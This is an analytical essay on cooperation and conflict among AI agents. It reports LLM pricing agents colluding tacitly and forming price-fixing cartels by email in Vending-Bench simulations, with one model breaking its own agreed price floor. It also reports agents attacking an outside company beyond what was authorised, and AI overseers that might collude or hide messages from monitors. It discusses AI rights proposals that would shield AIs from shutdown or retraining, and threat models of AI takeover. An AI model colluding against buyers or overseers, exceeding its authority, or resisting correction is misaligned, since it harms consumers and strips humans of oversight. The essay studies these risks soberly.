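These documents are guidance, research and requests for advice, so they don't bind Rowan's agent or its developer. Binding rules mostly cover relationships other than those between agents. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models and requires AI systems to identify themselves as AI to people. Older laws, such as the American law that lets consumers dispute fraudulent card payments, still apply to the agents' owners.

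### Objections to building it now

Critics can reasonably say that it is too early for common rules. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Standards written now could fit today's products poorly and be hard to replace, because an ID or a message format becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Reid and colleagues also warn that large vendors' incompatible systems could already lock customers in.

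Waiting doesn't avoid this problem, since companies will choose their own standards in the meantime. It makes more sense to start with measures that are useful even if few people adopt them. Chan and colleagues count the ability to review and reverse an agent's actions among these measures. Governments could delay making a single ID system compulsory until they have seen several in use.

Identity systems also threaten privacy. If every purchase and message carried a name, a leak could expose users to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, has made balancing oversight and privacy one of its priorities for 2026. Many transactions require much less information than a name. Rowan's agent could use cryptography to prove that it had $65 without revealing that it was willing to spend $100, which would also protect Rowan's bargaining position.

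*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) shows how an investigator might find an agent's owner without requiring everyone to register. The investigator places a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where a suspicious agent will read it. The company that runs the agent can then search its traffic for the canary and identify the account. The method detected canaries almost perfectly in tests where nobody tried to evade it, and it has tougher versions for owners who do try. The company still learns who the owner is, so the law would have to limit when it could search and whom it could tell.

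Whoever runs the infrastructure gains power over everyone who uses it. A company that earns money from ads might design a messaging system that doesn't let agents block them. Certifiers can also fail. TRUSTe sold privacy certificates to websites, often without checking the sites, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

Spreading control among several operators reduces this danger but creates another. Project NANDA at MIT is building an agent registry that many institutions will run together, with scores for qualities such as accuracy. Agents supply the reports behind the scores, so they could raise their allies' scores and lower their rivals'. Reid and colleagues note that no single operator would be responsible for the result. Independent audits and a right to appeal would help under either arrangement. Users would be safer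 still if they could take their agents' records to another operator.

Agents abroad or outside the scheme are harder to reach. *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 Évian summit, points out that multi-agent systems cross national borders. Some people run agents on their own computers, where no company can monitor them. Members of the scheme can refuse to trade with such agents, just as browsers warn people about insecure websites. If most sellers did so, honest users would have a good reason to join.

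That works for trade, because a sale needs both sides' consent. It gives much less protection to people an agent can harm without their consent, such as the nineteen sellers if the agent poses as a human customer. Governments would then have to help one another find the owner and enforce a judgment. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* suggests learning from maritime law, which obliges countries to cooperate over ships that none of them controls alone. Such cooperation would be slow and would depend on governments that may be using agents against each other.

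## When AIs cooperate against people

Escrow, contracts and shared records help agents keep their agreements, but outsiders may be better off when some agreements fail. Suppose two shops sell bicycle lamps, and each has an AI agent that sets its prices. When the agents compete, each shop earns 10 a week. When both keep prices high, each earns 16, and customers lose a total of 20. The shops gain 12 together, so society loses 8, because some people find the lamps too expensive and no longer buy them.

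Both agents did what their principals wanted, so there is no vertical problem. The two shops have no horizontal problem either, since high prices are a Pareto improvement for them. In the delegation games of Sourbut and colleagues, if a modeller listed only the shops as principals, welfare regret would be 6 when the agents compete and zero when they keep prices high. If the modeller also listed the buyers, competition would have the lower regret.

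### Telling collusion from cooperation

Collusion is cooperation that harms outsiders, but harm to an outsider isn't always a reason to object. If two lamp shops shared a delivery van and cut their prices, a third might lose customers, but buyers would gain, and few people would call this collusion.

Dafoe and colleagues give examples that are easier to condemn, such as students who share answers during an exam, reviewers who ask to be paid for favourable reviews, and companies that coordinate their prices. In each case, somebody outside the group relies on its members to act separately, whereas the third lamp shop isn't entitled to expect that of its rivals. An examiner can't tell what each student knows from thirty copies of one answer, and buyers get a low price only because each shop expects the other to undercut it.

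### High prices without a conversation

Suppose a shop that undercuts the other earns 18 that week, while the other earns 6. Each shop then does better by undercutting, whatever the other does, so the shops are in a prisoner's dilemma, which benefits buyers.

As in the sale by post, the shops can cooperate if the situation repeats. A shop that cuts its price first gains 2 once, but loses 6 in every later week if the other shop then competes permanently. Keeping prices high therefore pays whenever the chance of another week is above one in four. The agents don't need to exchange messages, because each can see the other's prices.

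In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could discover strategies of this kind by trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) explain that some economists doubted this would matter in practice, because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them. Language models come already trained, so Fish and colleagues tested whether they would also find such strategies.

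Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Each unit cost 1 to produce. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both firms would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92.

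Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The version that pointed out that lower prices usually increase sales led to an average price of 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. The other version, which only repeated the importance of profit, led to even higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

When the agents mentioned price wars in their notes, they nearly always treated them as something to avoid, which may be one reason for the result. To test whether this affected prices, the researchers rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and asked it for a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by almost as much. These effects are small, and only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in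 the notes mentioned price wars, so avoiding price wars probably explains only part of the result.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, and each firm earned about 27 per round, compared with 22 in the competitive equilibrium and 34 under a monopoly. Under the paper's demand formula, a rise from the competitive price to the monopoly price would cost buyers about 39 per round and earn the two firms about 23 more in total, which is close to the proportions in the lamp example.

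DeepSeek-V3.1 colluded less when Garra (2026) tested it in the same market in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. With the instructions that stressed profit, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the other instructions, the average price was below the competitive price.

These markets had only two sellers, and costs and demand hardly changed. Real markets are less stable, and a new competitor can disrupt tacit collusion. Fish and colleagues also found that when the two firms used different instructions, the firm with the more competitive instructions earned more. That gives each firm some reason to undercut the other, although both still charged more than the competitive price.

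There is some evidence from real markets too. German petrol stations began adopting pricing software widely in 2017, and Assad and colleagues reported in 2020 that margins rose by 28% where two stations competed. Collusion can also take forms other than price-fixing. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that sold several products divided the market between them.

### Cartels by email

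Agents that can talk may collude openly. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, has them manage competing vending machines in a simulation. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in that simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that a later model still joined cartels, but less often. The trend then reversed. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

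Another test put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in charge of competing vending machines for a simulated year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models could email one another under pseudonyms, and that they began to coordinate prices once they learned their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

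Like the sale by post, this deal failed because the parties could not bind themselves to it. All three models had been willing to fix prices, so nothing else protected customers.

### Who answers for the price

A shopkeeper who lets an AI set prices may not know that it is colluding with other sellers' AIs. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. Several honest shopkeepers could get the same answer, let the AI set their prices, and end up with something close to a cartel. This would be hard to prosecute under a law that requires an agreement between people.

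Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, who told an antitrust conference in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." In his view, a company needs somebody who understands how its pricing technology works. That standard is hard to meet, because the experiments show that one sentence of instructions can change the price and nobody can fully explain why.

Garra tested three remedies. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Charging the agents the damages they could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding an active third seller worked best. Garra tested each remedy on only one model, so the ranking is preliminary, but it is consistent with *CoopEval*, where changing the payoffs also changed what models did.

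The damages follow an idea from the economist Joseph Harrington. In his model, a fixed fine doesn't lower the price that a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge do. In the lamp example, each shop gains 6 a week from high prices and costs buyers 10, half of their total loss. If a court made the shop repay that 10 whenever it was caught, high prices would be unprofitable if the chance of getting caught were above 60%. With triple damages, the threshold would fall to 20%.

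### AIs that protect one another

The lamp shops profit from what their agents do, but AI systems might also cooperate against their own principals, and some plans for AI safety would then fail. People can't check everything a capable AI does, so developers have other AIs watch it. Allan Dafoe, who works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discusses this kind of oversight in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Several overseers might vote on whether an action is acceptable, and a disloyal one would find it hard to coordinate with others that were trained differently.

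Suppose each of three overseers misses one harmful action in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. A harmful action gets past a majority vote only if at least two of them miss it, which happens 2.8% of the time. If all three have identical blind spots, 10% of harmful actions get through, which is no better than with a single overseer. If they have agreed to protect the AI they are watching, all of them get through. The principal therefore depends on the overseers acting separately.

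In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that hundreds of agents under test had joined in an attack on an outside company. This was a failure of control rather than cooperation, because the agents worked together effectively but went beyond anything their principal had authorised. Greater skill at cooperating would probably have made the attack worse. If the principal had ordered the attack, control would have worked, and the company would have faced a horizontal problem instead.

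### The super-cooperative AGI hypothesis

Dafoe's "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" is that as AI approaches general intelligence, its skill at cooperating will grow until it can solve the world's coordination problems. If that is true, researchers can concentrate on alignment and leave arms races and climate treaties to AI. Critch and Christiano's commenters hoped for something similar when they suggested asking an aligned AI to design a cooperative one.

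AIs do have some advantages. They can exchange far more words than human negotiators would tolerate, and a developer can run many copies of a model to show how it responds to an offer. Dafoe also imagines putting two parties' agents in a sealed box that reveals only the deal they propose, or that they found none. The agents could then speak freely without exposing their principals' secrets.

But Dafoe doubts that such skill will come automatically. People predict one another fairly well because they share a biology and much of a culture, whereas AIs might have much stranger goals. For example, few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI that valued each extra dollar equally would be indifferent to that bet and would take it at slightly better odds, so a negotiator who expected human caution would misjudge it badly.

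Letting the other side inspect an AI might not help, because the AI could contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that completely changes its behaviour. Rob Wiblin, the interview's host, suggests that a country could add backdoors to its military models so that they would malfunction if an enemy stole them. This might deter theft, but it would also give other countries good reason to distrust any model they were allowed to inspect.

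The hypothesis could also be only partly true. Copies of one model may cooperate easily with one another, while the models of rival governments fail to cooperate. A company that used copies of its own model as overseers would then be exposed to collusion, and the governments could still go to war.

### When everyone gets better at cooperating

Even if the hypothesis is true, Dafoe points out that cooperation by definition benefits the parties to it, but not necessarily anyone else. Better cooperation also helps criminal gangs, whose members can't enforce their agreements in court. If AIs could deal with one another much faster and more reliably than with people, they might exclude people from their trade. This concern is part of the larger question of how people would fare among stronger AIs.

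Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless suggest that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to improve welfare overall. They reason that cooperation always directly benefits its participants and harms outsiders only as a side effect. Skill at coercion partly cancels out when everyone has more of it, much as two chess players who both train gain little on each other. They also point to history, in which larger cooperative groups, from cells to states, seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

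Much depends on whether capable agents are "widely shared". Two shops with capable agents may face thousands of buyers who have none, and then the buyers can't offset the shops' advantage. If the buyers had agents that could compare every shop or order together, the shops would find it harder to keep prices high. Wiblin raises the case of factory farming, which human cooperation made possible. Pigs and cows can't negotiate and can never catch up, and the historical argument looks weaker if their suffering counts.

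### The same tools serve peace and collusion

Earlier sections presented proving what one knows and binding oneself to a deal as ways to prevent war. Both abilities would be just as useful to a cartel. If the lamp shops' agents could read each other's programs, as in program equilibrium, each could keep its price high on condition that the other's program did the same. The shops could then collude even if they met only once. With a similar mechanism, the three vending-machine models would have kept their price at $2.15.

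Dafoe and colleagues look for abilities that help cooperation more than they help coercion. They suggest that non-binding talk may be one, because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. Agreements that bind several parties, such as legal contracts, may also be safer than threats that one party makes alone. These are reasonable ways to protect the parties to a deal, but they don't protect outsiders. A price-fixing pact is an agreement that binds several parties, and Sol's email was non-binding talk that the buyers couldn't ignore because they weren't on the channel.

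The source of the commitment matters more. Courts can enforce a contract to sell a bike and refuse to enforce one to form a cartel, because a judge can consider who else the deal affects. Software that enforces any agreement its users write does so without checking for effects on others. Developers could therefore prefer commitments that an institution can review and refuse to enforce. This would disadvantage rival states, which have no court they both trust and for which commitment through software seemed most promising.

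### Agreements that people can inspect

Where collusion depends on secrecy, letting people read what agents say to one another can help expose it. This would have exposed the vending-machine cartel immediately, since Sol proposed the price floor in plain English. It would have helped much less in Fish and colleagues' market, where the agents exchanged no messages and their private notes rarely mentioned a price war.

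Agents might also communicate secretly. In a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 got a secret message past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. Newer models may be better at hiding messages, but their overseers may also be better at detecting them. An inspector should therefore check the results of agents' actions as well as their messages, as a competition authority does when it compares prices with costs.

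Inspection also conflicts with Dafoe's sealed box, which helps negotiators because nobody outside learns what they said. Two governments might accept the box for a border dispute but reject letting a third party read the transcript. They could compromise by keeping the conversation secret and having humans examine the final deal closely. That is practical for a treaty, which people have months to read, but people could not review a million price changes a day this way.

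### Different models for different jobs

Dafoe's point about overseers suggests using models with different training, preferably from different companies. This reduces shared blind spots and makes secret coordination harder. Collusion is still possible, since the three models that agreed on $2.15 came from three companies. That agreement collapsed quickly, but Sol stood to profit by breaking it. An overseer needs a similar motive, so developers might reward it for reporting another AI's misconduct, while checking that it doesn't invent any.

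If Torges is right about separately developed systems, however, the diversity that makes it harder for AIs to collude can also make it harder for them to negotiate peace. Developers can reduce this conflict by treating overseers and negotiators separately. Overseers can be as different as possible and have no private channel to the systems they watch, while negotiators for rival governments can share standards and ways to make commitments. This approach doesn't work if one model does both jobs, and companies usually sell their models as general-purpose.

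### Giving weight to outsiders

Developers could also make agents care about people outside the deal. Charging high prices brings the lamp shops 12 and costs the buyers 20, so the shops' agents would reject high prices if they valued each unit the buyers lose at more than 60% of a unit the shops gain. But a shopkeeper would earn more with an agent that ignored the buyers, just as a driver did better with a loyal car than an impartial one. Damages of the kind Garra tested avoid this problem because they make the buyers' loss matter even to an agent that cares only about profit.

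If AIs are to avoid harming outsiders when they cooperate, somebody has to decide which outsiders count. A rule against harming any outsider would forbid a shop to lower its prices, since its rival would lose sales. A peace agreement can also harm outsiders. Two powerful states might avoid a war by dividing a weaker neighbour between them, and their agents would have served both states well.

Dafoe calls collusion among AIs probably one of the biggest safety downsides of his own field, and wants researchers to investigate it first. He still favours making AIs better at cooperating, because he thinks so much depends on coordination between the great powers. That is a strong argument for tools that help governments reach and keep agreements under human scrutiny, but a much weaker one for training every model to cooperate with every other, since some models will set prices and others will monitor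 for misconduct.

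## Whether humans and AIs can coexist peacefully in the long run

A shopkeeper still supervises the agent that sets a lamp shop's prices. Over time, some AIs may pursue goals of their own, and people may hand so many decisions to the others that nobody supervises them in practice. Whether humans could live in peace with such AIs is far more speculative than whether two shops' agents will collude, and views range from hope to near certainty of disaster.

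Peaceful coexistence here means that humans and AIs avoid damaging conflict, while humans keep their security and a real say in what happens. Humans have a real say if they can change a decision that matters to them even when the AIs prefer otherwise.

Humans could live in peace with AIs but have little say in how the world is run. Suppose the prize in Fearon's bargaining model is everything that humans and AIs both want, and that the AIs would have a 99% chance of winning a war but would lose the equivalent of 1% of the prize by fighting. They would reject any settlement that gave them less than 98%, so humans could have peace only by accepting 2% or less. If AI had made the world a hundred times richer, 2% would be twice everything people own today, but humans could still have no influence over the other 98%.

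This is the hard case because many people might call it a success, even though their safety would then depend on decisions they couldn't affect.

Humans could keep more if the AIs would lose more from a war. If a war would also destroy trade with humans that is worth 30% of the prize to the AIs, they would settle for 68%, and humans could have up to 32%.

### Trade as a reason not to fight

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to use law to create that kind of trade. They start from the present legal position, in which an AI is its owner's property. If the AI's goals differ from the owner's, the owner has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the authorities would help. The AI then has good reason to disable the owner and the authorities before they can act. With the AIs' payoff first, the situation looks like this:

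| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. The payoffs are invented, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation might be closer to Chicken or a Stag Hunt. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape.

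Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing to lose. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose humans can still make AIs work for them, but the law ensures that when the AIs obey, they get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. Then the AIs do better by obeying than by attacking, and humans do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone.

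That peace depends on convenient numbers, though. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only that much to divide, so they couldn't give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. Any improvement in the AIs' treatment would also leave humans with less, so the AIs would have reason to doubt that it would last.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights that benefit both sides, namely the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, since no court would be left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power. In their model, each exchange gives both sides a payoff of 3, while attacking a peaceful partner gives the attacker 5,000 once and ends the trade. After 1,667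 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it would have gained by attacking at the start.

The model includes neither the chance that trade might stop nor the parties' impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including impatience would generally just require more exchanges, but more exchanges are not always enough. If every exchange has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, each side can expect 1,000 exchanges worth 3,000 in total, and attacking is better. Trade is better only if that chance is below 6 in 10,000. More valuable exchanges would raise this limit, but people would have to remain worth trading with for a long time.

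War also remains a Nash equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. The new rights therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. If trade is worth 10,000, being 17% sure is enough. Salib and Goldstein point out that law can help each side predict what the other will do.

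Trade seems to make people less violent. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But all of this evidence comes from human groups, which were unlikely to outgrow their need for each other as completely as AIs might outgrow their need for people.

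### Whether people would have anything to sell

An AI that did every job better than people might still hire them. Salib and Goldstein explain this with a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees. An accountant would take a full hour but charge only $300, so she hires the accountant, who has what economists call a comparative advantage.

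Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might get people to repair its servers, because steering a repair robot would use computing time that it could spend on finding primes. In exchange, it could give them something it can easily provide, such as the formula for a vaccine.

An AI can gain from hiring people only if they don't use up whatever it is short of. People don't need computer chips to live, so hiring them can benefit an AI that is short of chips. But they do need energy. If an AI is short of energy and repairs servers more efficiently than people, it would do the repairs itself, and it would have an incentive to take over power production and "let humans starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it.

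Comparative advantage also shows only that trade can be better than no trade, not that it is better than robbery. Suppose an AI gains 15 units of value a year from a person's work after paying wages, but could produce 50 with the land and electricity that person uses. The AI would gain more by taking the land and electricity, unless the attempt cost it more than the difference.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to a wide middle range of AIs, which are strong enough that they might escape human control but too weak to be sure of winning a conflict with humans. They would deny AIs the right to improve themselves, because a sudden jump in power could upset the balance. That restriction is hard to maintain while companies compete to build stronger AIs, because improvements made by a company shift the balance just as much.

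Their proposal also makes the vertical problem harder. They count shutting down or retraining a misaligned AI as an attack, so a law that protected AIs from attack would restrict the tools people use to correct mistakes. If an AI were deceiving its owner while it accumulated money, people might lose their last good chance to stop it. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts could punish it for fraud or violence. This is a reasonable answer as long as the AI is weak enough for a court to punish.

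### Whose property the law would protect

Barnett (2024) said in a forum post that the paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* matched many of his own thoughts on AI governance. A broader case for law doesn't require AIs to need human labour. AIs with different goals would want a stable legal order so that they could plan ahead and trade with one another. Today's best AI will also be obsolete once better ones arrive, so it has reason to oppose any rule that lets the strong take property from the weak. If humans are among the weak owners, a ban on such seizures protects them too, much as most retired people keep their savings even though they couldn't defend them by force.

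The history of colonialism is a reason not to rely on this. In 1884–85 European powers met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, although they distrusted one another and had often been at war. No African ruler took part. An African king who expected to be safe because Europeans respected treaties would have been mistaken, since they could keep their agreements with each other while taking his land. AIs might likewise compete fiercely among themselves and still leave humans out of any settlement they reach.

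Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the dangers of superintelligence. An AI could take human property without losing the trust of other AIs, they argue, just as a farmer can take a hen's eggs without getting a reputation as a thief. Humans would also be left out of deals that relied on the parties inspecting each other or building a successor together, because humans couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership of most of the world to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice, an arrangement one can doubt will last without predicting when it will end.

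AIs may have less use than humans for law in general. According to the University of Oxford's announcement of a lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), law is valuable because people can process only so much information, have favourites and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those limitations have less reason to value it. But law also makes promises credible, and even a perfectly informed and unbiased AI would need some way to do that. If AIs couldn't reliably inspect each other, they might still need courts.

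Even then, the courts might serve only AIs. The colonial analogy convincingly shows that law among the strong doesn't automatically protect the weak, but it is less convincing as a forecast. African rulers hadn't trained the Europeans or written their laws, and had no large European armies loyal to them. Humans, by contrast, will start out owning nearly everything and may have many powerful AIs on their side.

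Robbing the weak can also hurt the strong. Salib and Goldstein's article gives the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which imprisoned wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. Foreigners who had lent money to those merchants couldn't recover it, so they became reluctant to do business with Portugal. AIs that had lent money to human companies would also lose if they let another AI seize those companies. But the Inquisition carried on, because it kept what it took while others bore much of the cost. Shared business interests therefore give AIs a reason to protect human property, but the AIs must still be willing and able to stop anyone who tries to seize it.

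### Many local AIs with limits

If the danger is that AIs will outgrow people, perhaps developers shouldn't build them to keep growing. *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, presents an approach that Audrey Tang and Caroline Green are developing at Oxford. The approach draws on the ethics of care, which starts from people's dependence on one another. Its six principles are attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. Symbiosis includes a sense of "enoughness", so that an AI made for a community doesn't always seek more. The institute offers the approach as a complement to existing alignment work.

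In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang models a local AI on the kami, a spirit in the Japanese Shinto tradition that may belong to a single river or tree. Tang explains that a river's kami has no ambition to manage the forest. Tang doesn't expect AIs to be this modest by nature, so engineers would have to give each one a cap on its resources, an expiry date and an agreement not to expand, and it would need new democratic approval for any wider task. Without these limits, Tang expects "imperial creep", in which a local AI gradually takes over more than people assigned to it.

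Two principles are meant to keep the local AIs from fighting. Under federation, they accept common rules for dealing with one another, as countries do in trade agreements. Under subsidiarity, a higher level acts only when a lower one can't solve the problem. A town's AI might manage the local stretch of river, while a regional one steps in when water released upstream would flood the next town. People also belong to several communities, so no single AI would run anyone's whole life.

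This arrangement doesn't require everyone to share the same values. Tang points to Taiwan's dispute over same-sex marriage, in which one side cared about the rights of individuals and the other about kinship between families. Once both sides understood this, the law could allow two people to marry without making their families kin. In another case, 447 citizens met in 44 online groups to discuss fraudulent advertisements, while language models combined their proposals. The final package, which included digital signatures for ads and liability for platforms, had more than 85% support across party lines.

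These cases are good evidence that people can settle practical questions without first agreeing on what is right. But the participants were citizens of one country, whose government could enforce the result. An AI stronger than the government could accept the rules only for as long as they suited it.

### If one AI breaks the limits

Suppose 100 AIs each control one unit of resources. Ninety-nine respect a cap of one unit, while the last one doubles its resources every year. After seven years it has 128 units, more than all the others combined. Suppose also that defence is three times as effective as attack, so the 99 can together hold off an attacker with up to 297 units. The expanding AI passes that limit in its ninth year, only two years later than it would have overtaken them without the defensive advantage.

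If each of the 99 had to defend itself alone, even with the same advantage, the expanding AI could defeat its neighbours after two years. The agreement to defend one another therefore matters more in this example than the strength of each defence. Acting early would be better still, since after three years the expanding AI has only 8 units against 99. The others could refuse to trade with it or cut off its electricity.

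Others can respond to an AI that exceeds its limits only if they notice, and a small violation may be much easier to hide than to detect. A rule that every AI must look after its community could also weaken as each AI learns to do the minimum that passes inspection. The ban on CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, is a partial precedent for limits. Countries agreed to phase out CFCs before alternatives were commercially ready on a large scale, and the deadline pushed companies to develop them. Limits on AI may be harder to maintain, because the alternatives to CFCs turned out to be affordable and nobody could have used better refrigerants to dominate the world.

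Tang relies on technology that favours defence, and wants digital infrastructure for agents to make decentralised defence easier. This would help by giving AIs that obey the rules more time to respond. But defensive technology may be available only in some areas. Secure software, for example, offers little protection against an engineered virus. A federation that could stop any defector would also need considerable power, and people would have to keep control of the federation.

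### Why more AIs may not be safer

In *What if there are lots of different AIs?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that a population of many AIs would be safer than a single ruler. They argue that a thousand AIs that each want something strange have no more reason than one to keep people alive and free. If developers could make one AI in ten care about people in the right way, those AIs might secure a tenth of the universe for humanity. But Yudkowsky and Soares think current methods are nowhere near that success rate, because developers can't specify what the AIs they train will care about.

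Their conclusion depends on alignment failing almost completely. If even a substantial minority of AIs were loyal to people, their numbers would matter a great deal, because they could warn people about the other AIs and bargain on people's behalf. Whether a minority could keep its share would depend on how well it could defend itself.

Well-behaved AIs might also lose ground to worse-behaved ones through a kind of natural selection. Even without genes, selection can work on anything that varies, passes on its features and spreads at different rates. Companies create those conditions when they copy successful models and drop the rest. An AI that never breaks the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught, so the less scrupulous AI may earn more and spread faster.

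Suppose 99% of AIs use a small share of their resources to protect outsiders and grow in number by 8% per generation, while the other 1% don't protect outsiders and grow by 10%. The less careful AIs become the majority after about 250 generations. If companies replace their AIs once a year, this takes 250 years, which leaves plenty of time to react. If they replace them every week, it takes less than five years.

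But people do much of the selecting, as breeders do with dogs, and they also influence which behaviour is profitable. A fine that lowered the careless AIs' growth by more than 2 percentage points would reverse the trend. In the *CoopEval* experiment, pressure to earn more also favoured models that cooperated well once they could sign contracts. Selection is therefore a reason to establish good rules early, but it doesn't prove that selfish AIs must win. It is more worrying when customers can't see the damage or when outsiders bear it, because they then have no reason to choose the more careful AI. It would be hardest to stop if AIs had already taken over making the rules.

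### Losing influence without a war

People could also lose their influence even if every AI obeyed its owner and nobody attacked anyone, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. Critch's example of company boards that keep reducing their meetings with an automated chief executive shows how this might begin.

AI could weaken people's power over their governments. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives even people without a vote some power over their rulers. For example, if taxes on wages provide 80% of a government's income, a general strike is a serious threat. If AI companies later provide most of that income and wages only 10%, the government can wait for the strikers to give up. Machines could also replace soldiers who might have refused to fire on the strikers.

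Ordinary people might still be comfortable, or even much richer than before. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and immigrants can have secure property without political rights, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of dealing with them. They suggest that AIs may therefore not need the vote. But humans could end up in the same position, with their property secure only as long as the AIs benefited from respecting it.

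Relying on AI may weaken people's ability to govern, even if the AI makes good decisions. Tang compares this to sending a robot to the gym in one's place. After a council has let an AI write its budget for twenty years, it may still have the legal right to reject the budget but no longer have any members who could write another.

Voting rights don't depend on doing useful work, and retired people have considerable influence in many democracies. People would also own shares in AI companies, and loyal AIs could warn them when they were losing power and help them organise. These are good reasons to think disempowerment isn't inevitable, but they depend on ownership being widespread and on most people having capable AIs working for them. If a few companies own nearly all the AIs, those AIs may be perfectly loyal to their owners and still help exclude everyone else.

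People who saw the danger would still have a horizontal problem. A town that insisted on making its own decisions might pay more for worse services than its neighbours, so each town would have reason to wait for the others to resist first. Governments could agree to reserve certain decisions for humans, such as whether to use military force. They could also publish how often people overrule AIs, though companies might learn to improve the figures without giving people more influence.

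### What the disagreement turns on

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to become so much more powerful than humans that humans will have nothing to bargain with. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade may not protect people from such AIs, but they expect a wide range of weaker ones to come first, and think comparative advantage might make people useful even to some very powerful systems. They therefore disagree mainly about how long AIs will stay weak enough for law to work. Decades would give people time to build up trade and test institutions, but if the period lasts only months, the legal order may not be ready before AIs become too powerful for it to work.

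The balance between attack and defence determines how much a gap in power matters. A weak party can be safe if a stronger one would lose enough by attacking it. Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote that humans might set up a "dead hand", an automatic system that would destroy resources AIs value if the AIs took over. In the bargaining example, this would increase the share humans could demand. However, an accident could set the system off, and the AIs might try to disable it before taking over.

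How well alignment has to succeed depends partly on how much AIs want. For example, if an AI wants as many prime numbers as possible and values a unit of resources in human hands half as much as a unit in its own, it will still take everything it can easily get, because it always values its own use more. An AI whose desire for resources levels off could leave a great deal to people even if it cared about them only slightly. Tang's "enoughness" would therefore be useful if developers could find a way to train it into an AI and keep it there.

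Aligning each AI with its owner wouldn't be enough to ensure peace, since loyal AIs can still fight for rival groups. Humans in general would be safe only if enough of these AIs served people who wanted others to be safe, or if rules and defences restrained the AIs that didn't.

People's usefulness to AIs matters most if alignment fails, because an AI that cares about people doesn't need to profit from them. Trade is therefore a fallback, and it becomes less reliable as AIs need human work less. Local limits and mutual defence could last longer, but only if the AIs that accept them remain stronger together than any that don't. There is a similar case for starting either plan early, because humans will probably never again have as much to offer or as much power to insist on terms.
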